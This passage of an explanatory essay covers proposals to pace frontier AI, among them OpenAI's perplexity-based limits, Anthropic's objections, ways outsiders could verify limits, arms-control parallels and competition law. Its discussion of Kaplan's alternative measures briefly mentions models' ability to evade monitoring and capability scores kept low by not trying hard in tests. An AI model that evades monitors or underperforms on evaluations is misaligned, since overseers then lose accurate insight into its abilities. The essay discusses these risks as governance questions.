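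A short pause therefore seems to hurt a leading developer less than the 0 in the example suggests. But each company chose when to stop and when to resume, so its rivals had no reason to count on the next pause.

### OpenAI's call for common limits

The idea of an agreement predates these pauses. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed first giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, then having leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, and finally seeking international agreements that include China.

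On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure the pace. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI and reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

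Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. In OpenAI's post of the same title, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

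Downes thinks this amounts to "saying there are no limits", which is too harsh on Pachocki, who proposed a measure and an example of a milestone. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without a penalty, the proposal can work only by increasing trust, but it gives rivals little reason to trust each other if nobody checks that they stay within the limit.

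### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it did not see in training. Suppose the next three tokens in a text are ones to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

- Multiplied together, these come to 0.1.
- The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77.
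- The perplexity is e⁰·⁷⁷, or about 2.2. The model predicts as well as if it had to choose between roughly two equally likely tokens each time.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (lower is better). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

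Perplexity can reflect improvements in training methods, which limits on computing power miss. California's law and the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than that to train (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

But two companies' log-perplexities are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's predictions add up to 100. Log-perplexity is this total divided by the number of tokens, so if one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their figures are 0.77 and 0.67. With a limit of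 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since companies could divide by the number of characters instead. Developers would also need to use the same text, which a neutral body could keep secret.

### How developers could game the limit

Developers usually have a reason to make their test results look better than they should. Under a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go, they would want worse results. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that developers could raise perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy to do on purpose, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game.

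For example, suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9. If its developer adjusts the output so that this becomes 0.8, the loss on that token more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22. The model's first choice stays the same, so it is just as useful. A tester could undo this trick by rescaling the probabilities. It would be harder to detect a developer that left out training data resembling the test and added it in a later stage of training.

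Even an honestly reported loss figure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a limit because it misses progress from reinforcement learning, developers can game it, and it could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

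Faisal reports the figures behind the first objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all the progress between them. Loss has improved much faster since then, so a limit would affect more models now, but it would still miss gains from training after pretraining.

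Kaplan's third objection may be the most important for safety. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Anthropic trains models by reinforcement learning in thousands of settings and has evidence that flawed settings contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could make models behave worse.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to check. A developer can get a low capability score by not trying hard in its tests. METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether research had doubled in speed depended on records that outsiders could not see. Kaplan therefore wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

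### What outsiders could check

Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power, or make developers wait before using a new model, than limit what models can do. If companies only agree not to build more capable models, their researchers can keep finding better methods, and progress may jump when the limit ends. Amodei has proposed a delay of this kind, in which developers would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced new models for AI research.

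| Promise | Evidence | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a set time between training and release | Training records and the release date | Keep making small changes and backdate the end of training |
| Keep perplexity above a limit | A neutral laboratory runs the model on secret text | Make the model predict that text badly |
| Stay below a cap on computing power | Chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records | Use better methods, or rent chips elsewhere |
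| Delay the use of new models in research | Internal logs and auditors with staff access | Let a few employees use the model unofficially |

A delay before release is the easiest kind to check, but it doesn't stop companies from racing each other internally. A delay in internal use would slow that race, but nobody could check it from public information. An agreement could include both delays and let auditors check the one on internal use.

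### Agreements between states

No regulator can fine a country that breaks an agreement. Other states can only watch for cheating and threaten to resume the race themselves. Emre Kazim draws a lesson from SALT I, the arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, in *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Inspections on Soviet soil were politically unacceptable, so each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other technology.

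SALT I also shows the danger of limiting only what is easy to see. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on pretraining could similarly push developers towards reinforcement learning.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but they don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model over the same 90 days would take 15 megawatts a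 year later and 5 megawatts the year after that.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly record traces of the model they were training, inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and developers would have to produce training records that matched. States would also need to track who owned the chips. This could reveal much more than satellites can, but it requires inspections like those the Soviet Union refused in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of missile sites in a 1987 treaty, so attitudes can change, though that change took 15 years.

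For now, a narrow agreement is more likely than a general limit on pace. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify that the other is complying, but each has a strong reason of its own to comply. They are much less likely to keep a limit on how capable models may become without enforcement, because the country that breaks it may gain a lead. Developers would also need much better security first, because slowing down would not protect either country if one could steal the other's best model.

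### Competition law

Even companies that trust each other may not be allowed to agree to slow down. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products looks very much like one. Safety is not automatically a defence. In a 1978 case, an engineering society argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would not accept that competition itself was harmful.

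EU competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal requirement. An agreement on AI testing might protect the public rather than harm it as that one did, and EU law allows some exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But no court has applied such an exception to AI, so a company's lawyers will not want to rely on one.

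Developers would be safer adopting their limits individually, as Pachocki's plan would let them do, although a court could still find an agreement behind matching decisions if the companies had discussed them in private. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a legal limit, because American law generally protects joint lobbying. A statute would also add the penalty needed in the two-developer example when the payoff for shipping alone is 5.

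### Slower releases and better governance

Kazim doubts that a slower pace would do much for governance. He argues that collective restraint has to work against a market that rewards speed, whereas an outside check can exist within it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) goes further, predicting that no company or country will stop first. She proposes that developers register frontier models before release, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to their test environments. None of this requires anyone to slow down. Both work in AI auditing and would gain from more of it, but their point is sound, because officials who lack staff and legal powers won't acquire them just because companies wait.

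Pacing could still be useful. August also reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build a mechanism for a possible future pause. This is more practical than calling for an immediate stop, because the government could set up the tests and legal powers before it needed them.

The length of a pause matters less than what people do during it. A pause before release doesn't help outside researchers test a model if they get access only when it goes on sale. An agreement could give testers access at the start of a 45-day delay, require them to report by the end, and extend the delay only if they find a serious danger.

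Someone also has to decide when a longer pause ends. Pachocki wants developers to wait for a milestone in monitoring, but Stein-Perlman thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If the parties can't define that evidence in advance, they should at least agree on who will judge it, and it should not be the companies waiting to release.
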